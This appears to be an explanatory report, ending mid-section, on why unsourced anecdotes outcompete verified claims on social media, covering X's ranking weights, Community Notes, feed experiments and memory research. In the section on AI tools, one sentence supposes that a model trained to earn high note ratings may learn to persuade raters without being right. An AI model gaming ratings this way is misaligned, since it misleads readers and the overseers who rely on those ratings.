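# Why unsourced anecdotes outcompete verified information on social media, and what AI fact-checking can do about it

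## Anecdotes, verified claims and the tools that check them

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok mix news reports, personal stories and rumours in a single feed, and let people post without evidence. After the US presidential election of 2016, many researchers began to study whether poorly supported claims do better there than sound ones. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, counted 118 academic papers from 2011 with "misinformation" in their title, abstract or other catalogue data, and 3,380 from 2023. Researchers still have no agreed definition of what makes an individual claim misinformation, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, so narrower terms are safer.

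An anecdote is an account of a single case, true or false, offered as evidence for a broader claim. An unsourced claim comes without a link, document or named source that a reader could check. Verified information is a claim that someone has checked against evidence that others can inspect.

### Four kinds of post

In late August 2024 a resident of Springfield, Ohio, wrote on Facebook that a neighbour's daughter's friend had found her lost cat being carved up to eat at a Haitian family's home. According to the Dayton Daily News' *Woman who posted viral Springfield cat-eating claims*, the neighbour later admitted that she did not know the cat's owner and had no proof. WCPO reported that local law enforcement refuted the rumour.

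Other anecdotes are true but unrepresentative. In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune ran a story under a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The death was real, but a reader can't learn anything about vaccines from it without the base rate, meaning how common something is in the whole population. Here, that requires knowing how many people had received the vaccine and how many healthy people die in any two weeks without one. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes another case, a widely read story before the 2020 election about military ballots found in the trash, most of them for Donald Trump. The headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

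A third kind is unverifiable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, worked with academics to define what fact-checkers can check, and they excluded statements of personal experience such as "I can't save for a deposit." *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes these as claims that nobody can check with publicly available information, though the speaker's bank could probably tell whether this one is true.

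The fourth kind is the verified post, such as one that links to an article on the Springfield rumour by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact traced the story to a private Facebook group and reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had interviewed the woman who posted it. A reader who doubts this origin can follow how PolitiFact traced it.

Whether a claim is sourced is therefore a separate question from whether it is true. At about one in the morning in May 2011, Sohaib Athar, an IT consultant in Abbottabad, Pakistan, tweeted that a helicopter was hovering over the town. His only source was what he had heard himself. The BBC's *Bin Laden raid was revealed on Twitter* recounts that he was describing the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and that he learned this only when President Obama announced it. The tweet was true, but for some hours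 no reader could have told it from an invention. It is just as ordinary for a post to link to an article that is itself false.

### What it means to outcompete

One claim can outcompete another in reach, belief or memory. Reach is the number of people who see a claim. Belief is how many people accept it, or how firmly. Researchers often measure discernment, the difference between a person's belief in true claims and in false ones, because a reader who doubts everything will reject falsehoods without being good at telling them from true claims. Memory is what stays with people over time. Studies of memory have found a story-statistic gap, meaning that a story's effect on belief fades more slowly than a statistic's. Belief residue is the influence a claim keeps after the reader has learned that it is false or irrelevant.

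A more persuasive post can have less effect overall if fewer people see it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook from the first three months of 2021, and defined a link's impact as exposure combined with persuasive influence. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on their work, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more per view to lower people's intention to get vaccinated. But they drew only 8.7 million views, while the Tribune story alone reached more than 50 million users. The estimated total effect of unflagged vaccine-sceptical links was 46 times larger than that of flagged links.

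### How posts reach readers, and who checks them

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by the predicted chance that a user will like, share, reply to or keep watching each post. X published much of its code in March 2023, so outsiders can see how its ranking works. As Li and Gao describe it, the system first gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows, and a simple model narrows them down. A larger neural network then estimates how likely the user is to reply to, repost or like each remaining post, click on the author's profile, watch the video or react badly. The system ranks the posts by a weighted sum of these estimates, none of which concerns whether the post is true.

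Fact-checking happens separately, and mostly afterwards. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues describe professional fact-checking as four steps: monitor the media, detect a checkable claim, check it, and publish the result. Each step takes people, and there are few of them. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on June 1, 2026, down from a high of 464 in 2024. Platforms have been some of the most important customers, paying or partnering with fact-checkers to judge posts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended that arrangement in the United States in 2025.

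In its place Meta adopted a version of Community Notes, the system on X in which users write notes on posts. A contributor marks a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", writes an explanation and adds links. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Readers see it only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, and the system enforces this condition with a formula, which Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out:

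$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $r_{un}$ is the predicted rating that user $u$ gives note $n$. The term $\mu$ captures how generous raters are overall, and $i_u$ how generous this one is. The product $f_u \cdot f_n$ captures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. It is large when the two line up and negative when they clash. The note's helpfulness score is $i_n$, its appeal after the other terms are accounted for. Suppose a thousand people on one political side love a note and a thousand on the other hate it. The viewpoint term explains almost all of that pattern, so $i_n$ stays low and the note stays hidden. $i_n$ rises when both sides like a note, because the viewpoint term then explains little of the ratings.

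The rule for displaying notes is strict, and only about 10% of the notes people write on X ever appear in public, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. The rule tests agreement rather than accuracy, so a correct note that one camp resents will fail. Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that X's software also bars every "not misleading" note from display, however well people rate it. Community Notes can therefore mark a post as misleading but cannot confirm that a surprising one is true.

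People disagree about whether such notes can replace professional fact-checkers. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta began testing them in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America in September 2026, and that its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions, urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them. During the test, the professional programme continues and the public cannot see the notes, according to Loupia's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026).

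### Three kinds of AI tool

The most visible AI checker is a chatbot that users call into a thread. On X, anyone who doubts a post can reply with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's own AI assistant, answers publicly underneath. Users have called on Perplexity, an AI search service, in the same way. In the sample that Wack and Warren collected in January and February 2026, Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. No person reviews the answer before it appears. The chatbot responds to whatever users doubt, while professional fact-checkers choose which claims to check.

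Li and colleagues, including members of X's Community Notes team, proposed letting large language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots) submit notes to the same pool as human contributors. The model would pick a post, search for sources, weigh them and draft the note. Only humans would rate the notes, under the usual rule of agreement, and Li and colleagues argue that this division of labour would let the public trust the system. A known weakness is that a model trained to earn high ratings may learn to write notes that persuade raters without being right.

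The last tool, Google's AI Overviews, is outside social media, but readers may turn to it after seeing a claim there. An AI Overview is a short answer that a version of Google's Gemini model writes from retrieved web pages, with links to the pages it cites. It normally appears above the ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. People checking a rumour often phrase it as a question, so they are likely to see an Overview. The main question is whether the Overview is a grounded answer, meaning one whose cited pages support its claims.

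### Three ways to measure the quality of information

Researchers have three quick ways to tell good information from bad across millions of posts. Much of the apparent disagreement about facts in this field arises because studies use different measures.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are the closest measure of whether a claim is true, because they judge the claim itself. But they exist only for claims that somebody chose to check, and those are disproportionately false. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that true or mostly true verdicts make up 11% of articles at PolitiFact and 29% at Snopes, both American sites. A sample built from verdicts therefore contains few true claims, and those few are unusual because each looked doubtful enough to check. It also contains hardly any personal experiences or stories that are true but unrepresentative. For example, no fact-checker flagged the story about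 the doctor, which had no factual errors.

The most common measure is the source-credibility rating, a website score that researchers use as a stand-in for the truth of posts that link to the site. At NewsGuard, trained journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. The method is cheap and works at any scale, and a rating is available as soon as a post appears, long before anyone could have checked the claim. Different raters of news sites also agree closely. Researchers agree less on which scores count as low credibility. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) uses a cutoff of 39, while *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) uses 30.

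The larger problem is that a post with no link has no website to rate. Of the 40.3 million election-related tweets from 2024 that Li and Gao analysed, 9.9% contained a link, and the researchers could label only 2.2% as coming from high- or low-credibility sources. On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, 8.7% of posts had a link, and NewsGuard had rated the site in about 16% of those cases, or roughly 1.4% of all posts. Researchers usually drop the rest. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) acknowledges that the method cannot assess text-only posts. Not all posts without links are unsourced claims. Two thirds of the election tweets were replies, many of which presumably assert nothing, and a post can name its source in words. Still, the method cannot assess the Springfield post about a neighbour's daughter's friend.

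Judging links by their source can also misclassify them. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object that the method treats everything an unreliable site publishes as untrue, although people who shape opinion for a living avoid lying where they can. They quote Allied guidance from the Second World War against telling any lie that the enemy might discover. The opposite mistake matters as much here, since a link to the Chicago Tribune would normally count as good information even if the headline left a false impression. So when a study reports that "misinformation" spread faster or slower, it has usually compared links to two sets of websites, and applying the finding to anecdotes without links requires further argument.

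Whether a claim comes with a source is the measure closest to this report's subject, but researchers have used it least. Wack and Warren sorted Grok's replies by whether they gave a link or named a source (30.4%), referred to unnamed reports or searches (59.8%) or offered nothing (9.8%). The same scheme could be used for users' posts, but it would put Athar's tweet in the bottom group and would count links as sources even when they do not support the claim beside them. Such links are common enough to matter. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them.

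Because these measures are so partial, the same evidence can support quite different views. One is that engagement-based ranking gives unsourced claims their advantage, another is that human memory and judgement would favour a good story under any ranking, and a third is that the harm is much smaller than the alarm about it. The debate over AI tools is about narrower questions. Can an AI check be right when a claim is only an hour old, or when no public evidence bears on it? Does a correct check change what readers believe, and does the change last for weeks? How many of the people who saw the post ever see the check, and does it arrive in time to slow the post's spread?

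## The view that platform ranking favours unsourced claims

Most platforms choose which posts to show people by predicting how they will react. Someone who doesn't check a claim can post it within minutes, in whatever wording will get the most likes. Checking takes time, and the resulting post has qualifications that make the claim duller and often a link that takes readers off the platform. If the ranking counts reactions and ignores evidence, the unchecked post should reach more people than it would under a ranking that took evidence into account. People who hold this view can accept that readers enjoy a good story, but they claim that a different ranking formula would produce a different result with the same users and posts.

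Position affects how much attention a post gets. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts. Each screenshot held ten posts, and participants had two minutes to pick up to three to read. The researchers rotated the order, so the same post appeared at the top for some people and further down for others. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%, though participants rarely said that position had influenced them. Position made no significant difference to how trustworthy a post seemed.

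### How X turns predicted reactions into a ranking

X's published code makes it the easiest large platform to examine. Once the 2023 system had narrowed down its 1,500 or so candidate posts and predicted how the user would react to each, it calculated a score:

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted chance that the user will take action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight X gives that action. Li and Gao list the main weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A 1% chance of a reply therefore added as much to the score as a 27% chance of a like.

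The current system has the same form. On August 13, 2026 X released the code that it actually runs, including the weights, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported for the Russian news site SecurityLab. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and two others search for posts elsewhere. The system discards duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, and posts that the user has already seen. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then predicts the user's reactions, and X combines them with these weights:

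| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy a link to the post | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote (repost with a comment) | 5 |
| Send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Click on a link to an outside site | 0.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

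Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take the action, so the large negative weight on reports doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes. After the release people began saying that it did, and a day later X's developers added a note to correct them. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

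X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. It also lifts some new posts from small accounts to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives them a trial audience. Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that early likes help determine which of these posts get the trial. Someone with no reputation can therefore find an audience for a striking story if the first few viewers like it.

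Nothing in this formula depends on whether a claim is true or has a source. Negative feedback comes closest, because a viewer who sees that a post is false may report it or tap "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on such feedback in the 2023 formula because it lets people improve their own feeds. But viewers can use the same buttons on an accurate post that annoys them.

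A bias towards poor information could also arise earlier, when the network makes its predictions. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that a model trained on past reactions learns to show people whatever has drawn attention before. According to the institute, populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of that attention through emotional content, insults and disinformation. If so, removing an explicit bias from the code would leave the learned one in place. The mechanism is plausible, but reading the code can't establish how strong it is.

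The weights also keep changing. Mick found that by early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had moved to −55.72. In October, Musk announced two changes intended to make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The Knight Institute warned that people could use published weights to manipulate the ranking. Four days after the August release, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) passed on advice about how to work with them. Such advice helps unsourced claims more than verified ones, because someone inventing a story can fit it to the formula, while a fact-checker has to report what the evidence supports.

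### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two posts about the same subject are competing for one place in a user's feed. One is an anecdote without a source, and the other is a report with a link to its evidence. The network predicts a 1% chance that the user will reply to the anecdote, a 6% chance of a repost and a 30% chance of a like. For the sourced report it predicts 1.5%, 1% and 5%. These figures are invented, and they leave out all other actions. With the 2023 weights, the scores are:

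$$S_{\text{anecdote}} = 13.5(0.01) + 1.0(0.06) + 0.5(0.30) = 0.345$$

$$S_{\text{report}} = 13.5(0.015) + 1.0(0.01) + 0.5(0.05) = 0.2375$$

The anecdote ranks higher even though the user is more likely to reply to the report. The next version of the formula has two changes. The reply weight drops to 5.0, as it did on X in August 2026, and an invented rule halves the score of any post whose reply chance is under 1.2%.

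| Scoring rule | Anecdote | Sourced report |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights | 0.345 | 0.2375 |
| Reply weight cut to 5.0 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2023 weights, with halving | 0.1725 | 0.2375 |
| Reply weight cut to 5.0, with halving | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Cutting the reply weight widens the anecdote's lead from about one and a half times the report's score to more than twice. Halving the anecdote's score because it has few expected replies puts the report ahead under the original weights, but leaves the anecdote slightly ahead under the lower reply weight. A rule like this therefore has to be set with the weights in mind.

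The result also depends on actions that the example leaves out. A 1% chance that the user would copy a link to the sourced report would add 0.2 to the report's score under the August weights, putting it ahead at 0.31. A 0.4% chance that the user would tap "not interested" on the anecdote would lower the anecdote's score by 0.17. The example shows that the formula allows an anecdote to win on likes, but how often this happens depends on the reactions that real posts get.

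### Quick reactions, slow reactions and a proposed gate

Li and Gao set out to measure this on X. They start from the widely reported finding that false news spreads further, which other researchers dispute, and propose that the cause is the way X's ranking formula adds together its predictions of different reactions. A like or repost takes one click and often no reading, while a reply or quote requires someone to read the post and write something. When the predictions are added, a post expected to get few replies can make up for it with likes. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, meaning that one kind of reaction can substitute for another at a fixed rate. Changing the weights changes the rate but still allows the substitution.

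The researchers tested this idea on posts about the 2024 US election that linked either to sites on a list of low-credibility publishers or to mainstream news outlets. To separate the type of engagement from the amount, they compared posts with the same total engagement. The average low-credibility post got 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while the average high-credibility post got 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Both got about eight likes. Excluding likes, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with a low-credibility post and 46.4% with a high-credibility one.

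A reply may not show much thought, since many replies to political posts are insults and people can provoke replies on purpose. X seems to share this concern. Mick reports that in November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, they stop predicted replies from counting in the ranking, though Mick could not confirm that this was in force. Li and Gao tried three other ways of dividing reactions into quick and slow, and their main result held each time. That makes the result less sensitive to how any one reaction is classified, but it doesn't show that the slow reactions were careful.

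Outsiders can't change X's formula to test the effects, so Li and Gao built a simulation of the system. They trained a smaller ranking network on 18 features of accounts, posts and posting times. Its score determined how many simulated exposures each post received, and the simulation then generated reactions at rates fitted to the real data. They ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through each of several formulas, 100 times per formula.

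Their preferred fix is a gate that lowers the score of any post unlikely to draw slow reactions:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \cdot \sigma\left(\frac{S_{\text{slow}} - \theta}{c}\right)$$

$S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, $\theta$ is a threshold that the platform chooses, and $c$ sets how sharply the gate closes. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold, so a post far above the threshold keeps nearly all its score and one far below loses most of it. The halving rule in the invented example is a crude version of this gate.

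In the simulation, the gate shifted the difference in average exposure between the two groups by about 38 exposures per post in favour of the high-credibility group. For comparison, a post with a median score received about 101 exposures. Halving the reply weight shifted the difference slightly in favour of the low-credibility group. Li and Gao also tried 2,083 sets of weights without a gate, and 74.3% of them helped low-credibility posts. Even counting only replies and quotes produced 6.9% of the gate's effect. When they tested the weights that X adopted in August 2026, which also set the quote weight at 5.0, the difference hardly changed. The large change in the invented example is therefore a poor guide to the average post.

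On these figures, a platform could probably adopt the gate without giving up much, and it would not have to rule on what is true. At a threshold of 2, the gate reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8% of its previous level, while the top fifth of the ranking stayed almost the same and expected engagement per exposure rose. But the simulation kept the network fixed, so it captures only the immediate effect. Over time, X would retrain the network on new reactions, and people who post for attention would look for ways to attract replies.

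A more serious qualification is that, among 18,884 original X posts with a credibility label, the average low-credibility post received only about a third as many impressions as the average high-credibility post. Li and Gao describe the gate as narrowing a gap, which wrongly suggests that low-credibility posts are ahead. The argument is that these posts get more exposure than they would if X required slow reactions, which can be true even if they get less exposure than mainstream news overall. The simulation therefore supports a claim about a design choice but gives no evidence that poor sources are outcompeting good ones.

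The gate also does little to demote misleading claims. Li and Gao had a large language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts without access to the credibility ratings of the linked sites. The gate moved the posts rated misleading down slightly less than the others. They also checked 851 posts with Community Notes, nearly all of which marked the post as misleading. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes. Reliance on quick reactions therefore seems to be linked more to certain publishers and their audiences than to false statements. Li and Gao conclude that a ranking system would need information about the claims themselves, such as fact-checkers' verdicts, to demote misleading posts reliably.

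There is even less evidence about unsourced claims, because posts without a link had no credibility rating and could not enter the main comparison. Li and Gao ran one check on unrated posts, mixing 5,000 of them with 5,000 rated ones. With the gate on, the unrated posts rose slightly on average and made up only 18% of the tenth of posts that fell furthest. Most unrated posts have no link, and nobody has separated out the anecdotes among them, but a gate that requires replies could easily help a rumour that many people want to discuss, such as the Springfield cat story.

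### What happens to posts with links

Comparing posts with and without links comes closer to testing whether ranking favours unsourced claims. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) used the view counts that X began to display in 2022. They analysed about 4.3 million posts on military aid to Ukraine and 35 million on the 2024 US election, and gave each post a visibility score that accounts for the author's popularity. The median score of posts with an outside link was about one-eighth that of posts without one in the Ukraine data, and about one-quarter in the election data.

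The gap did not depend on the political leaning or reliability of the linked site. A post linking to a careful newspaper appears to lose visibility much as a post linking to a conspiracy site does. X's system may therefore disadvantage people who link to their sources, even if it doesn't favour falsehood in general. Those who want to keep their audience then have a reason to leave the link out, and without it readers can't check the claim against its source.

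Galeazzi and colleagues had no access to the live ranking system and do not claim to have proved what caused the gap in visibility. Links appear in advertising and spam as well as in sourced claims, and visibility scores were even lower for automated accounts and accounts that often post links. Adjusting for the author's popularity doesn't correct for such differences in content. To isolate the effect of a link, a researcher would need to post the same claims with and without one, from comparable accounts.

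X denies that it penalises links, and says that posts with links naturally draw fewer likes. The August weights are compatible with this explanation. They give a click on an outside link a small positive value, and the weights that Antipov lists include no deduction for a link. But they also show how posts with links could rank lower without a deliberate penalty. A 10% chance that the user will follow a link adds 0.02 to the score, the same as a 4% chance of a like. A reader who follows the link, spends ten minutes on the article and never returns to the post contributes very little, and less than one who likes an unsupported claim in passing.

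So X's denial may be accurate, and its ranking may still put links at a disadvantage. The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. X could remove a hidden penalty, but if posts with links rank lower because readers leave before reacting, it would have to give more weight to the click or find a way to tell whether the reader found the linked page useful. X might be moving in the opposite direction, since Mick found an unused rule in the code that would cut the score of posts from unfamiliar accounts by 70% if they drew far more link clicks than usual.

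The same unused rule would apply to posts with more than seven reposts per hundred likes. Li and Gao's data suggest that this would do little to separate good sources from bad ones, although it looks similar to their idea of holding back posts that people pass on without discussion. In the posts they matched on engagement, the averages work out at about 46 reposts per hundred likes for low-credibility links and 40 for high-credibility links, so the typical post in either group would be far over the limit.

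### How platforms treat news

News organisations publish much of the checked information on social media, and ranking can affect them whether or not a given post contains a link. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, Germain Gauthier and colleagues compared the ranked "For You" feed with a chronological one (Nature Asia, 2026). The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and more posts by activists, and made traditional news outlets less prominent. Using it also shifted people's political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. The finding about news outlets is some of the best evidence from X for the ranking explanation because it concerns what real feeds contained, but it does not show whether the posts that replaced the news were poorly sourced.

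*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) draws on 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to early 2025, along with 7.9 billion reactions to them. Reactions to news fell by 78% on average between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 other large pages, belonging to sports leagues, shops, restaurants and streaming services, rose by 78%.

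Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post, so Talaga and colleagues looked for other explanations for the fall in reactions. News organisations had not cut back their posting, Facebook had not lost users, there was no similar fall on other platforms, and general interest in news had not dropped. The ranking is therefore the likely cause, and Meta had openly said that it was reducing news and political content. In 2018 it had already prioritised posts from friends and family over posts from media organisations, which favours the part of Facebook where personal stories circulate.

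Yet Meta chose this policy, and engagement-based ranking did not produce it by itself. Engagement seems to have favoured low-quality outlets, which averaged 2,924 reactions per post across the study period, compared with 1,433 for medium-quality and 915 for high-quality outlets. The reduction in news then affected the low-quality outlets most. When Meta reversed its policy in January 2025, reactions to news recovered, especially to low-quality news.

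This history supports part of the ranking explanation, because it shows that a platform can make a whole class of information much less visible and that low-quality outlets gain when the platform stops limiting their reach. It doesn't show that anecdotes replaced news, since the comparison pages belonged to companies such as Walmart and Netflix. A policy that hurts low-quality outlets most could also improve the average quality of the linked news people see, even if they see less of it.

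### Ranked feeds against chronological feeds

The most direct way to test the ranking explanation is to compare a ranked feed with one that shows the newest posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person's ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

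Tweets in the ranked feed were considerably angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, based on the spread of ratings within the chronological feeds. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents. GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets were similar, which makes it less likely that the participants' own politics produced the result.

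Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen. This counters the common defence that engagement-based ranking merely gives people what they want. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets that people said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, though it may also have contained more political content that agreed with the reader. The people and the available tweets were the same, so the change in the feed came from the ranking rule, as the ranking explanation predicts.

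Milli and colleagues, however, measured emotion and hostility, not truth or sourcing. A tweet's tone doesn't establish whether its claims are true or well sourced. Li and Gao's election data suggest that anger is a weak proxy for a poor source. Posts with the most angry or disgusted language drew only a slightly larger share of their engagement from reposts, while the difference for posts with low-credibility links was about four times as large. The two feeds also differed in content as well as order, because the ranked one could include tweets from strangers.

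Trials on Facebook and Instagram measured the quality of sources, and the result went against the ranking explanation. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, these users saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms than users who kept the ranked feed. They also saw more political content and spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language, which fits what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on users' political knowledge or polarisation.

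Removing Facebook's ranking increased people's exposure to poor information, when it should have reduced it if ranking were the main cause. One explanation is that the ranking was never purely engagement-based. Facebook had been demoting misleading content and unreliable publishers, and a chronological feed removes those demotions along with the predictions of likes and comments. A chronological feed also favours accounts that post often, whatever the quality of their posts. Because the trials removed Facebook's whole ranking system, they can't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

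The timing of the trials also caused a dispute. In November 2020, during the election period, Facebook introduced a temporary intervention to improve the quality of news in its feed. Talaga and colleagues cite an analysis of browsing data from 1.3 million Americans, which found that daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the change, but their monthly traffic hardly fell. Other researchers later objected that the trials had compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked feed, which made Facebook's normal ranking look better than it was.

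The objection weakens the trials as a defence of ordinary ranking, but it also counts against the idea that ranking inevitably favours poor sources. If Facebook could cut exposure to low-quality publishers by adjusting its system for a few weeks, then ranking can either raise or lower that exposure, depending on the inputs the company chooses. But such adjustments rely on ratings of publishers, so they cannot demote a neighbour's story about a cat, and the trials did not measure how many such stories people saw in either feed.

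## The view that people remember and share stories more than evidence

Some people think anecdotes have an advantage because of how readers respond to them. They argue that people remember a story longer than a statistic, struggle to disregard it even after learning it is false, and share it more readily. If they are right, anecdotes would outcompete verified information however platforms ranked posts. This view fits the finding that chronological feeds showed Facebook and Instagram users more untrustworthy content than algorithmic feeds did.

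### What people remember a day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked people to estimate, for each of three invented products, how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. Every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%. For one product, participants then received a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story, which gave the verdict of a single review and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, a man named Justin went to a sushi restaurant where the fish looked stale and the waiter was rude. Participants received no information about the third product.

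Participants gave estimates immediately and again a day later, and accurate answers raised their chance of winning $30. They knew the information would still matter the next day. The first estimate should already reflect the many differences between stories and statistics that could affect belief. Participants learned nothing new overnight, so any change in the second estimate had to come from memory.

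In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the three researchers reported that among 984 participants, statistics at first moved beliefs by about 20 percentage points and stories by about 18. A day later, the effects had fallen to about 5 points for statistics and about 12 for stories. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), puts the declines at 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. An experiment that ended on the first day would not have shown that stories had the more lasting effect.

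Most of the gap came from outright forgetting. When asked what they remembered about each product, participants failed to recall the information in 73% of cases with a statistic and 39% of cases with a story. The gap almost disappeared among people who correctly remembered what kind of information they had received and whether it was positive.

Graeber and colleagues explain this through cues and interference. A cue, such as the name of a product, brings back memories that resemble it, but other memories that also resemble the cue compete to come to mind. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, use a formula for this kind of recall, which in simplified notation is:

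$$p(d) = \frac{S(c, d)}{\sum_{d'} S(c, d')}$$

Here $p(d)$ is the chance that cue $c$ brings memory $d$ to mind, and $S$ measures how similar the two are, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every memory that might come up, including $d$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has a similarity of 0.8 to its cue, a statistic has 0.3, and each competing memory has 0.1. With two competitors, the story comes to mind 80% of the time and the statistic 60%. With five, the figures fall to about 62% and 38%, and the gap widens from 20 percentage points to 24.

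The experiments showed a similar pattern, and the gap grew as the number of products rose from one to three and then six. Asking participants to imagine a typical review while looking at a statistic did not change their first estimates, but it made the statistic's effect last longer. Stories lost their advantage when participants saw several that resembled each other. The evidence on whether a story's similarity to its own cue matters is less settled. The 2022 paper reported weak support, while the 2024 version reports that recall improves with this similarity.

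Someone scrolling through a feed sees far more than six items, so on this account they should quickly forget a statistic presented without a story. But feeds also repeat similar stories. A hundred similar posts about vaccine injuries would interfere with one another in memory, and a reader might forget every individual case but keep a general impression. The experiment used invented products, so its percentages are not forecasts for real claims.

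It also compared two formats, and either can carry verified information. PolitiFact's account of the Springfield rumour is a story about a neighbour, a friend and a missing cat, so readers should remember it better than a table of crime figures. The story-statistic gap therefore puts verified information at a disadvantage only to the extent that fact-checkers publish their findings as numbers and summaries.

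### What remains after a correction

Forgetting can't explain why a story would influence someone who has just learned that it doesn't apply. Musolff and colleagues studied this influence by removing the delay. Their 1,500 participants judged four invented companies, each with a mix of positive and negative analyst evaluations. Participants estimated the share that were positive, again from a starting point of 50%, and saw one analyst's recommendation for each company. For two companies, the analyst only called the company good or bad. For the other two, the analyst also gave a paragraph of reasons, such as an exceptional leadership team. Half the participants read the recommendations, and the other half watched an animated analyst deliver them on video.

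There was an even chance that the analyst had been talking about a different company. Participants gave one estimate before learning whether the recommendation applied and another afterwards. If it did not apply, it contained no information, and the second estimate should have returned to 50%. Ordinary corrections are less clear-cut, because a reader may reasonably suspect that the fact-checker is wrong or that the rumour is partly true. But the set-up resembles one common kind of misinformation, in which people attach a real event to the wrong place or time.

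After an irrelevant recommendation without a story, estimates remained 1.3 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction of the recommendation. After an irrelevant story, they remained 4.2 points away. This gap was larger for stories on video (5.2 points) than in text (3.3 points), but the increase from adding a story did not differ significantly between video and text.

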